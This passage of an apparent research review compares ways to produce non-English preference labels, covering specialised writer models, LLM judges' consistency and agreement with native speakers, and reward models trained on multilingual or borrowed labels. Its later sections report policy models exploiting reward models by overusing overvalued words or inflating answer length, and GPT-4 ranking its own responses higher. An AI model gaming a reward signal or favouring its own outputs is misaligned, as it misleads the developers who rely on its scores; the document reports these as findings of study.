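| Two general models | 18% |
| Two specialised models | 9.5% |
| One of each | 86% |

Replacing both writers with specialised models would halve the number of pairs that teach the pronoun, but annotators could compare finer points, such as which of two polite messages sounds warmer. A mixed pair teaches the pronoun best. However, if the specialised model also writes longer messages, its responses will win for their Hindi and the reward model may learn to prefer longer messages. Meta's rule of taking the two responses from different models would have produced mixed pairs if only one of the models was specialised.

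Guo and colleagues tested an extreme form of this contrast in Chinese. They used human-written essays and answers to questions as the preferred responses. To produce the rejected responses, they had a model translate the same texts into English and back. They kept only pairs that were similar in content but different in wording. No annotator compared the pairs, because the human-written text was always treated as the preferred one.

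After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.1's grammar divergence when answering questions fell from 12.2 to between 9.4 and 9.8, depending on which model had produced the rejected responses. On essays it fell from 12.6 to 11.8 with one set of rejected responses and hardly changed with the other. Its vocabulary barely improved on either task, and its CMMLU scores did not drop. In one essay, the original model ended its description of a contest with "the winner was announced", a passive that is grammatical but rare in Chinese. The retrained model wrote instead that the fastest competitor had won.

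So pairing natural text with unnatural text can teach a model to write more naturally, at least by the researchers' own measures. But people wrote the natural text, and a specialised model may not write well enough to replace them.

### Discarded labels and the cost of editing

Meta trained only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better" and dropped those with similar responses. If 40% of the pairs written by a weak model received one of these two grades, compared with 60% of the pairs written by a stronger model, the stronger model would yield 50% more usable labels for the same annotation work.

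But it is unclear whether better writing leads to stronger preferences, because two good responses can be as hard to choose between as two bad ones. As Llama 3 improved from round to round, Meta gave it more complex prompts in areas where it still did badly. Meta does not report how many multilingual labels it dropped, or whether the share fell when it used the expert model.

Better drafts probably reduce the work of editing. Meta first used machine-written examples to teach the model that wrote the responses the basics of using tools such as search engines, and reports that annotators then had fewer edits to make. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, says that for complex multilingual data, trained annotators corrected a model's drafts when Cohere wanted more data and wrote responses themselves when it wanted high quality. Cohere also found in human evaluations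 that models' responses matched or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. Neither company has published how much time a better draft saves.

When responses need less editing, the edits can be less informative. If both messages say *tum*, a skilled annotator can change the better one to *aap*, and the label then records a preference for *aap* that the original pair could not show. A specialised model that already writes *aap* saves her that work, but it no longer prompts her to record the preference. Editing makes human experts and specialised models partly interchangeable, because a skilled annotator can supply the good Hindi herself if the developer pays for her time.

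### When a different model takes over

A reward model trained on labels of the temporary model's responses must rank another model's responses. Meta ran six rounds of training and collected new labels in each. It trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Meta also had the newest model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best as training examples.

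The specialised writer should help here if its Hindi resembles the finished model's Hindi more closely than an unfinished general model's does. That is likely but untested. Any advantage should shrink with each round, because the finished model writes the new responses.

Guo and colleagues provide limited evidence that changing the writer does little harm. They trained Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 on preference pairs whose rejected responses came either from the model being trained or from the other model. Across two tasks and two measures of naturalness, the other model's responses gave the better result in five of eight comparisons. But the preferred responses were always the same human texts, so only the rejected response in each pair changed.

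A developer could test this argument by having the same annotators compare pairs of responses from a general model and pairs from a language-specialised one, then training a reward model on each set. The test would be which reward model better predicts native speakers' choices between the finished model's responses. Meta had everything it needed to run this test, but its report contains no such result.

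### Choosing a different writer for each language

*Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024), from Cohere, reports the largest published experiment with regional writers. It tests whether a model learns more from several teachers than from one, where a teacher is a model that writes example answers for a student model to imitate. The experiment involves no preference labels, so it is evidence about who should write the responses but not about whether annotators judge good responses more accurately.

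The pool contained nine teachers of about 8 billion parameters each. Three were widely used models: Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, which Cohere built for 23 languages. Four were regional models for Germanic, Slavic, Romance and East Asian languages (the last group included Turkish), and together covered 15 languages. The other two were a Turkish model and Qwen2, which the study treats as a Chinese specialist although it supports about 30 languages.

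Odumakinde and colleagues compared three ways of assigning prompts to teachers. Fixed routing sends each prompt to the regional model for its language. Reward-based routing has all nine teachers answer and keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest. Learned routing trains a small model to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone, so only one teacher has to answer. The baselines were a single teacher for all prompts, a random teacher for each prompt, and machine translations of Llama 3's English answers.

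Each student learned from answers to 10,000 prompts in seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian. GPT-4 then compared the students' responses. The gains in the table appear to be the percentage by which wins exceed losses, so 34.7% would mean about 135 wins for every 100 losses. The last column is the average score on three tests of inference and common sense. The student averaged 58.41 on these tests before training.

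| How the study chose the teacher | Gain over students of single teachers | Gain over random choice | Inference and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher for everything | | | 58.98 |
| Random | | | 59.05 |
| Fixed routing | 34.7% | 76.8% | 59.87 |
| Reward-based routing | 56.5% | 119.5% | 59.53 |
| Learned routing | 25.6% | 40.6% | 59.25 |

The fixed routing result is the most relevant to Meta's method, because fixed routing relies on models that specialise in groups of languages. All three methods gained more over random choice than over single teachers, so variety alone did not help. Answering directly in each language also mattered, as a student trained on Llama 3's answers in each language beat one trained on its translated English answers by 48.9%.

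The 56.5% figure needs some caution. The study also reports reward-based gains of 56.1% for Turkish and Ukrainian and 35.7% for the other five languages, a seven-language average of about 41.5%. Learned routing gained only 3.2% over Gemma 2, the best single teacher. The student trained with learned routing also wrote much longer answers, averaging 242 tokens compared with 144 for students of single teachers, and an LLM judge may reward length. Length is less of a concern for fixed routing, whose student averaged 160 tokens. No native speakers checked the results, and the prompts were translations from English.

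The results of reward-based routing only partly support using language-specialised teachers. Llama 3 answered 60% of the English prompts and Aya 23 answered 53% of the Arabic ones. Qwen2 received 30.7% of the Chinese prompts, but the Turkish model received only 0.6% of the Turkish ones. Most of the Turkish prompts went to Aya 23, a multilingual model that Cohere's reward model evidently scored higher. The regional models handled 18.7% on average.

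### What specialisation can cost

A branch that trains on 90% multilingual text sees much less of the English text, code and mathematics that dominate the main mix, so it may lose some of its earlier knowledge. If the tenant asked how much notice his landlord must give before evicting him, a specialised model might answer in excellent Hindi but give the wrong period. An annotator who knows Hindi better than tenancy law could easily prefer that answer.

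The students in *Multilingual Arbitrage* showed no such loss. Fixed routing, which used the regional teachers, had the highest average on the tests of inference and common sense. But those tests don't cover mathematics or legal facts, and the differences between students were under one point.

Some developers try to keep both sets of skills by merging the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged models specialised in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish with models that already followed instructions. No merging method was best for all languages and models, so a developer has to test several for each case.

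In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) used merging to build regional versions of a small Cohere model that covers 70 languages. They fine-tuned copies on data for groups of regions, then merged each copy with a version trained on all regions. The regional versions improved translation by up to 5.5 points in South Asia and by 1.7 on average in Africa, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Translation scores are weak evidence of how well a model would write two messages for an annotator to compare.

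### Whether general models have caught up

*Tiny Aya* also shows how Cohere's approach to writing training data had changed since 2024. The regional models were now the finished product, and three large general models, Gemma 3, Command A and DeepSeek-V3, were the teachers. Each teacher wrote an answer in the target language, and Command A combined the best parts. The smallest teacher has about eight times as many parameters as Tiny Aya. For a developer of small models, using a much stronger general model to write the data is probably easier than training a specialised one.

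Meta had no such option in 2024, at least among its own models, because it was training its largest model yet. When trained on code, the smaller Llama 3 models improved by learning from a larger model's answers, but the largest did not benefit from its own. Meta had to add a check that ran the code in those answers, and no comparable automatic check exists for whether a Hindi response is polite.

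General models tend to write more naturally with each generation. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 beat their predecessors on every measure that Guo and colleagues used, although Mistral's newer model improved only in Chinese. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 12 billion parameters, so today's largest models may write more naturally than these did. Developers can also improve a general model's writing with little effort. Every model wrote more natural Chinese when Guo and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese instead of English, but in French the effect varied from model to model.

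Size alone may not close the gap between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four Qwen-3.5 models on tasks such as searching for information and following instructions in 11 languages. The average success rate rose from 10.5% for the weakest model to 20.0% for the strongest, but the gap between languages remained. These tests measure task completion rather than writing quality, so a model could fail them in Hindi and still write a good note to a landlord in Hindi.

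The languages in which general models are weakest seem to be the best candidates for a specialised writer, but they also have the least training text. Even a deliberate effort to balance languages may not make up for this. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya did relatively well in the languages with the most data, but worse than other models of up to 9 billion parameters in those with less data. In Standard Arabic it scored 94.9%, close to the 95.6% of the best model of any size. In Amharic, which Cohere included in its training, it scored 92.0%, while at least one other model reached 99.1%.

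## Language models as annotators in many languages

In Thai or Hindi, the annotator who chooses between responses may be another language model. *JAI-1*, for example, took its Thai preference labels from GPT-4o's scores. A model can label thousands of pairs of responses overnight for much less than a translator would charge. Developers need to know how often its labels are right in each language, and whether a specialised judge model does better than a general one.

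The experts in this section are models used as judges. Some specialise in a language, while others specialise in a task through training on examples of good judgements. Human annotators provide the standard for comparison and, in one Chinese project, the labels that a model learns from.

### The same answer in different languages

If a language model judge accepts an answer in German, it should accept the same answer in Thai. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges for this kind of consistency. They used five datasets that each repeat the same content in several languages and together cover 25 languages. The datasets include questions about a passage, mathematics problems, translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges saw one answer at a time and marked it correct or incorrect. In a second version, they graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu then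 calculated Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate annotator. A kappa of 1 would mean that a judge gave every answer the same verdict in every language it appeared in.

They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The language-specialised model they tested was Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for many languages.

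| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Estimated match between two languages | Kappa, yes or no | Kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 85% | 84% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 82% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 82% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The third column estimates how often verdicts in two languages matched, calculated from kappa. Every answer in the test was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct", and kappa is not very informative when nearly all verdicts are the same, as with the Bengali ratings in *METAL*. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers about passages, so its verdicts in two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance. Its kappa of only 0.14 implies that they matched about 96.1% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study,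 0.54, on summaries, where its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time.

Fu and Liu conclude that multilingual training does not directly improve consistency. Aya Expanse ranks first for matching verdicts, but a judge that called every answer correct would score higher. Better evidence in its favour is that it did about as well as Qwen-2.5 with less than half the parameters. It did badly on mathematics, where it rejected 44% of the correct answers and its verdicts in two languages matched about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Fu and Liu suspect that knowing the language was not enough because its training gave little weight to mathematical reasoning.

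Consistency with English verdicts also depended on the language. For questions about passages, Cohen's kappa between verdicts in English and those in German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. For mathematics, Llama's verdicts in English and Telugu had a kappa of 0.002.

Two simple remedies helped a little. Asking GPT-4o for a short explanation along with its grade raised kappa on the passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32 with general instructions, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with detailed ones. Fu and Liu also took a majority vote of Aya Expanse, Llama and Qwen. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests, but more consistent than the best in only two. Voting therefore helps developers avoid relying on the worst judge when they don't know which one it is, but if they know the best judge, using it alone is usually better.

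### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Fu and Lu (2026) used a more balanced test in *When Languages Disagree*. They randomly paired each question with a correct or an incorrect answer, so a judge that guessed or always said "correct" would be right about half the time. One of the datasets they used, XCOPA, contains questions about cause and effect in 11 languages, including Thai, Indonesian, Tamil and Quechua.

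| Judge, on XCOPA | Right verdicts | Kappa | Estimated match between two languages | Right verdicts after Fu and Lu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 0.40 | 71% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.6% | 0.12 | 57% | 60.6% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 53.7% | 0.13 | 57% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8% | 0.18 | 77% | 85.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.5% | 0.18 | 80% | 88.6% |

By kappa, the small Qwen model looks more than twice as consistent as GPT-4.1, although it is right far less often. Much of this difference again comes from the kappa formula. On a second dataset, of short-story endings, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time. Two verdicts on the same answer can differ only if one of them is wrong, so its verdicts in two languages must have matched at least 89% of the time. With correct and incorrect answers equally common, their kappa must be at least about 0.78, but the published figure is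 0.29.

The published kappas are therefore probably based on whether the judge was right in each language, not on which verdict it gave, and the estimates in the table assume this. If so, GPT-4.1 was more accurate and more consistent than Qwen, and its kappa is low because two accurate sets of verdicts match so often by chance.

Qwen's result still shows how a judge can be consistently wrong. Its verdicts in different languages matched about 71% of the time, compared with the roughly 51% expected if its errors had been independent, so it must often have made the same mistake in several languages. BLOOMZ, whose original training covered many languages, did worst of the five, but it is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about multilingual training today.

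Fu and Lu's method uses inconsistency to find verdicts worth a second look:

1. The judge translates the question and answer into several other languages.
2. It gives a verdict and a reason in each language.
3. If the verdicts differ, it receives all of them with their reasons and judges again.
4. The process stops when all the languages agree, or after three rounds.

This raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on XCOPA. A plain majority vote across languages was right 49% of the time on XCOPA, compared with 59% for the Qwen judge alone. With more than three rounds of the full method, consistency kept rising while accuracy fell. Fu and Lu attribute this to the extra rounds pushing verdicts in different languages towards agreement and suppressing useful disagreement, including correct verdicts.

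The method also assumes that the right verdict is the same in every language. That holds for a question about cause and effect, but not for the tenant's note to his landlord, because the choice between *aap* and *tum* is lost in English translation. A judge that ignores every distinction English lacks would be perfectly consistent but wrong in Hindi. A good judge would change its verdict between the two languages, which a test that uses the same content in every language cannot reward.

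### Agreement with native speakers

Comparing a judge with native speakers avoids this problem. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, using over 20,000 human judgements of texts in nine languages. GPT-4 gave most texts the top grade, even where people disagreed or graded lower. This bias towards high grades was clearest in languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Czech.

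The researchers then shuffled a tenth of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 again how natural the text sounded. In one of three writing tasks, its grades for Chinese and Japanese didn't drop. The researchers mention flexible word order in those languages as one possible reason. GPT-4 gave the same grade all five times when they repeated a prompt, so checking its consistency would not have revealed the problem.

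In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with native speakers of ten Indian languages. The speakers worked for Karya, an Indian data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities. They labelled 21,690 pairs of responses from 30 models, with three speakers labelling each pair. They also scored single responses for truthfulness, language and how well they did the task. GPT-4 did the same work with similar instructions.

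| Task and prompts | Kappa among people | Kappa between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| – on cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| – on health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one response | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| – on cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| – on health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 agreed with people much more when choosing between two responses, as in preference labeling, than when scoring responses. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the researchers compared it with the combined label of three people, which should contain fewer random errors than one person's. Agreement also varied widely between languages. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, but in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi its agreement with them was very low. Each language had only 20 prompts,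 so a few unusual ones could have changed its result.

GPT-4 nevertheless ranked the Marathi models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A ranking of models can be accurate even when many of the labels are wrong, so a good ranking doesn't prove that the labels are fit for training.

Some of GPT-4's errors also followed a pattern, so more labels would not average them out. When people thought both responses contained made-up claims, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also ranked its own responses 1.4 places higher on average than people did.

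In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement. They designed their method to generate preference data in any language but applied and tested it only in Chinese. Three doctoral students, all native speakers, labelled 300 pairs of responses, and six models labelled the same pairs.

| Annotator | Average agreement with the three people | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 84% | 80%, 90% |
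| Llama-3.1-70B | 84% | 79%, 89% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 79%, 89% |
| Command R+ | 83% | 78%, 88% |
| Mistral Large | 83% | 78%, 86% |
| Qwen2-72B | 79% | 74%, 83% |
| People with one another | 78% | 77%, 80% |

DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies and were probably trained on more Chinese text than the others, so they are the closest in this group to language-specialised judges. Their origin made no visible difference in Chinese, where one ranked first and the other last. With only 300 pairs, the gaps among the top five are too small to be meaningful.

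These figures are raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance, so they look too high next to *PARIKSHA*'s kappas. If each response won half the time, 84% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.67. That is still well above 0.49, and close to the 0.63 to 0.66 that *Who Pays More for Safety?* reported in 2026 for a judge in English, Korean and Chinese.

The pairs in *TaP* were probably also easier to judge. Jin and colleagues collected responses from 65 models, the largest with over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and kept five varied responses for each prompt. Their prompts cover 724 university subjects, while the three students had research interests in computer science. A student who can't check an answer about pharmacology may judge it by how clear and complete it looks, which a model can also do.

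The six models agreed with one another about 93% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with people. If their errors were independent, each model would need to be right on about 96% of pairs to agree that often. That seems unlikely given how often people disagreed with them, so the models probably share many of their errors, and asking all six would add little to asking one. The high agreement rates also do not extend to harder kinds of judgement. The best judge that *JuICE* tested on its finished dataset missed more than half of the errors that native speakers had marked.

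### A few human labels to filter many model labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, made the strongest case for specialisation, also in Chinese. They specialised the judge through its training labels. Their test set, CheemsBench, contains five responses to each of 2,492 prompts. People compared the responses in overlapping groups of three, and an algorithm merged the results into a ranking, treating responses as tied where the comparisons conflicted.

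Wen and colleagues built their training set, CheemsPreference, in three steps. People first labelled responses to 3,260 prompts in the same way, which gave 37,618 comparisons. The team then trained a reward model on those labels. Finally, GPT-4o compared responses to about 28,000 prompts, and the reward model filtered GPT-4o's labels.

The filter also removed circles from GPT-4o's labels, which sometimes have A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A reward model gives each response one score, so its ranking can't contain circles, and the filter kept only the labels that fit that ranking. Wen and colleagues also balanced the data so that the longer response did not win too often.

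They tested each step by training reward models on different parts of the data, always starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The Chinese score below is the average of the share of comparisons a model got right and the share of prompts on which it got every comparison right. RewardBench is an English test.

| Training labels | Chinese score | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 0.549 | 0.822 |
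| GPT-4o, balanced for length | 0.571 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by the human-trained model | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human labels only | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| Human labels and processed GPT-4o labels | 0.657 | 0.919 |

Training on human labels alone worked better than training on GPT-4o's, although the finished dataset has nearly nine times as many comparisons from GPT-4o. Keeping only the GPT-4o labels that a human-trained reward model agreed with closed about 85% of the gap. On CheemsBench, GPT-4o judged about 68% of comparisons correctly, averaged over the two groups of prompts, and the human-trained reward model about 84%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 62% of pairs and both be wrong on 5%. The filter would then cut the share of wrong labels from 32% to about 8%, but discard more than a third of the labels.

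The filter would miss errors that the two models share. If both score a stiff, translated opening higher, the filter keeps the wrong label. It also keeps mainly labels that the human-trained model would have given, which may be why adding them to the human labels raised the Chinese score by only 0.01. A developer with 37,000 good human comparisons gains little in Chinese from 330,000 more labelled by GPT-4o. The gain on the English test was larger, and Wen and colleagues attribute the human-only model's weaker English result to its small training set.

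The Chinese test may favour the human labels, because people labelled the training and test sets by the same procedure. A model trained on the human labels could learn habits of those annotators that other Chinese speakers don't share. However, Wen and colleagues also used 26 reward models to pick the best of 32 responses to new Chinese prompts, and had people rate the picks. Scores on CheemsBench predicted these ratings better than scores on a version labelled by GPT-4o.

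The filter should work in other languages if the developer can pay for the first step. In Hindi, the trusted set would need mixed pairs of *aap* and *tum*, labelled by people who notice the difference.

### Judges trained for the task

CheemsBench also allows a comparison of general models with models already trained to judge responses. The table shows how often each model picked the better response, for prompts from public datasets and real user instructions.

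| Judge | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 64.0% | 72.7% |
| Doubao-pro, general, from China | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general, from China | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| CompassJudger-1-14B, trained to judge | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, trained to judge | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after training on CheemsPreference | 85.7% | 83.2% |

The two Chinese general models beat GPT-4o on public prompts but lost to it on users' instructions, so having more Chinese text in training again gave no consistent advantage. Training a model to judge helped a little. CompassJudger did slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B with a fifth of the parameters. Training on Chinese labels helped far more, improving Qwen's results by 12 to 15 points. Some of that gain may come from the change in format, since the trained version scores responses directly while the original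 writes out a choice.

GPT-4o's results here are also well below the 84% agreement that GPT-4 reached in the same language in *TaP*. GPT-4o is unlikely to be a worse judge of Chinese than GPT-4, so the difference probably comes from the pairs and how people labelled them. Developers therefore can't use the agreement rate from one project to predict the rate in another, even within one language.

Other developers have trained judges for many languages at once, including Hercule, a Llama-based judge for cross-lingual evaluation, M-Prometheus and mR3. These models spare developers the price of a large commercial judge, but whether they outperform one depends on the labels they were trained on. In *MENLO*, training on human labels improved a small Qwen judge only slightly, and it barely beat GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on those labels. The larger gain in *CHEEMS* came from about 37,600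 human comparisons in a single language, while *MENLO* had about 4,400 pairs across all its languages. The two studies also used different models, tests and annotators, so this is only weak evidence that labels in the target language matter more than how many languages a judge covers.

### How often researchers check their judges

For *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz, Adelani and colleagues (2026) searched the main archive of language-processing papers as it stood in November 2025. They found 33 papers that used a model to judge text in several languages or in languages with little data. The judge was a GPT model in 26 of them, sometimes alongside other models, and 15 of the 33 relied on a single family of models.

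| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or known answers, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Checks are therefore common in the 23 papers, but they do not always cover the languages being judged. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used models to judge text in languages with little data. One of these used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali, citing earlier work on the range of languages it handles. Another treated a model's preferences as the correct labels in 18 languages, including Thai, Indonesian and Telugu.

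Seven of the 33 papers used a judge model trained for evaluation, but they were no more likely than the others to check their judge. Three of the seven, all using a model called JudgeLM, did not check it against people or known answers, compared with only five of the other 26.

The survey excluded papers in which models only label data, for example to train other models. It therefore covers judges that score finished systems, and can't show how often developers check the models that produce their preference labels. Errors in preference labels matter at least as much as errors in scoring, because a language model trained on the labels will repeat them.

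Checking a judge in one more language takes few labels. If native speakers label 300 pairs and the judge agrees with them on 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that works in Hindi but not in Marathi, provided the pairs resemble the ones it will label.

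## Whether better non-English labels produce better models

Agreement figures can't show whether labels improve a model. To find out whether Korean or Polish labels help, a developer has to train a reward model on them and test the result. The developer can count how often the reward model picks the better of two responses, or use it to train a language model and test that model's answers. These two kinds of test gave opposite results for HelpSteer3-Preference.

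### Two reward models from one dataset

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on the dataset's multilingual subset and the other on its three English subsets, which together are about four times as large. They tested both on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, where the task is to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

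| Test | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| – easy pairs | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| – normal pairs | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| – hard pairs | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| – knowledge | 70.8% | 66.2% |
| – reasoning | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| – mathematics | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| – coding | 66.7% | 59.5% |

"Easy" and "hard" refer to style. A pair is easy if the right response is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and hard if it is shorter or plainer.

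The multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench comes from the hard pairs, where length misled it less. When both responses were short, the English model's accuracy was 84.6% and the multilingual model's was 84.7%. When the wrong response was wordy, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

Response length in the training data may explain this. In the English subsets, the preferred response was on average 9 to 19% longer than the rejected one, compared with 3.6% in the multilingual subset. The multilingual annotators may have cared less about length, or the responses they saw may have differed less in length. Either could explain the result even if the annotators didn't judge Korean or Polish well. Dataset size doesn't seem to be the reason, since a model trained on the 9,125 English samples of HelpSteer2-Preference scored only 64.5% on the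 hard pairs.

The JudgeBench result is less certain because the test has only 350 questions and the English model leads by 15. If the two models made unrelated errors, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

A reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower on both tests than the models trained on only the English or only the multilingual data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the different ways the subsets treat style. The combined data worked better for reward models that write a critique before giving a score. One such model trained on all the data scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, higher than its English-only and multilingual-only versions.

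### The reversal after training

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used RLOO, which samples four answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score higher than the others. For comparison, they repeated the training with an older NVIDIA reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Reward model used in training | Its RM-Bench score | Arena Hard | MT Bench | WildBench | Average answer on Arena Hard |
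|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 | 3,020 characters |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 | 2,946 characters |
| Older English | 70.7% | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 | 3,558 characters |
| English | 79.9% | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 | 10,203 characters |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. Part of the English model's success may come from its length bias, since the answers more than tripled in length and the LLM judges that grade these tests may reward long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the older English reward model made answers only 18% longer and still reached 80.7 on Arena Hard.

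The training runs also differed in length and learning rate. The run with the English reward model lasted 430 steps, and the run with the multilingual reward model lasted 90. The English run used a lower learning rate because an earlier attempt at the higher rate collapsed around step 140. The run with the older English reward model is a fairer comparison because it lasted 100 steps and used the same learning rate as the multilingual run. But each language model still trained on the prompts that went with its reward model, which were in English for one and in 13 languages for the other, and Wang and colleagues tested both models in English.

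All five tests, from RM-Bench to WildBench, are in English, and Wang and colleagues report no results in any of the 13 languages, so the scores can't show whether the multilingual labels helped the people they were meant for. For example, if a French annotator marks down the informal *tu* in a letter to a landlord, Arena Hard can't test whether the reward model learned from that label. The smaller length bias also raises the RM-Bench score even if the model's French hasn't improved. The scores would look much the same whether the labels had greatly improved the model's French or made it worse.

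### Labels borrowed from another language

A developer might not need French labels if English ones worked just as well. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human labels in one language and used it to improve a model that writes in another. Their labels were judgements in each language rather than translations. They had good-or-bad ratings for summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and preference labels for conversation in English, Spanish and Russian.

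They used each reward model both to train the language model with reinforcement learning and to pick the highest-scoring of several answers the model wrote. Native or advanced speakers compared the resulting answers with those from the original model, and preferred the new ones in up to 70% of cases or slightly more. Sometimes a reward model from a different language worked better than one trained on labels in the target language.

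Wu and colleagues suspect that the same-language reward models were easier to exploit. A model that writes Spanish can learn to overuse words that a Spanish reward model scores too highly, but it will rarely produce the English words that an English reward model may overvalue. The scores weakly support this explanation. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

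English was most often the best source language. Wu and colleagues suggest that English may have more and better annotators. If so, the success of labels borrowed from English would be evidence that label quality matters. Their data give this explanation little support. The amount of reward-model data in each language did not correspond to how well that language worked as a source, and human raters of the summaries agreed 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish.

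More troubling for anyone who evaluates labels through reward models, the models' accuracy hardly predicted their usefulness. Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by the reward model's accuracy and by the improvement it produced, and the rank correlation was only 0.1. On Vietnamese summaries, the Vietnamese reward model did about as well as always giving the more common rating, yet it was the most useful one for improving English summaries with reinforcement learning. HelpSteer3-Preference showed the same mismatch between accuracy and usefulness.

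Summarization is a favourable task for reusing an English reward model in other languages, because a summary that leaves out the main event is bad in any language. But English training data has no examples of choosing between *aap* and *tum*, the polite and familiar Hindi words for "you". Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on tasks that depend on culture, and they tested only languages with relatively plentiful data.

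### English labels against their own translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, make the bolder claim that English preference data is a "lingua franca" for reward models. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the reward model trained in the test language, then the accuracy of the one trained in English.

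| Test language | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0%, 79.3% | 75.5%, 78.1% | 81.0%, 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0%, 79.0% | 75.8%, 79.0% | 79.1%, 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3%, 71.6% | 68.5%, 72.8% | 72.7%, 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6%, 70.2% | 69.4%, 72.2% | 69.6%, 70.7% |

Among the small models, English training scores higher in every comparison, by an average of 4.0 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average lead is only 0.4 points, and in Spanish, English training scores lower. Spanish training gave that larger model its best result on the Chinese test, 73.2%, ahead of both Chinese and English training.

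Much of the lead also comes from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. Without it, the small models' average lead falls from 4.0 to 1.5 points, and in Chinese the models trained on Chinese do better. On Chinese chat, they score 14.0 points higher with Llama and 11.1 higher with Qwen. Chat is the category closest to the tenant's note, so the overall average is a poor guide for a developer who cares about tone.

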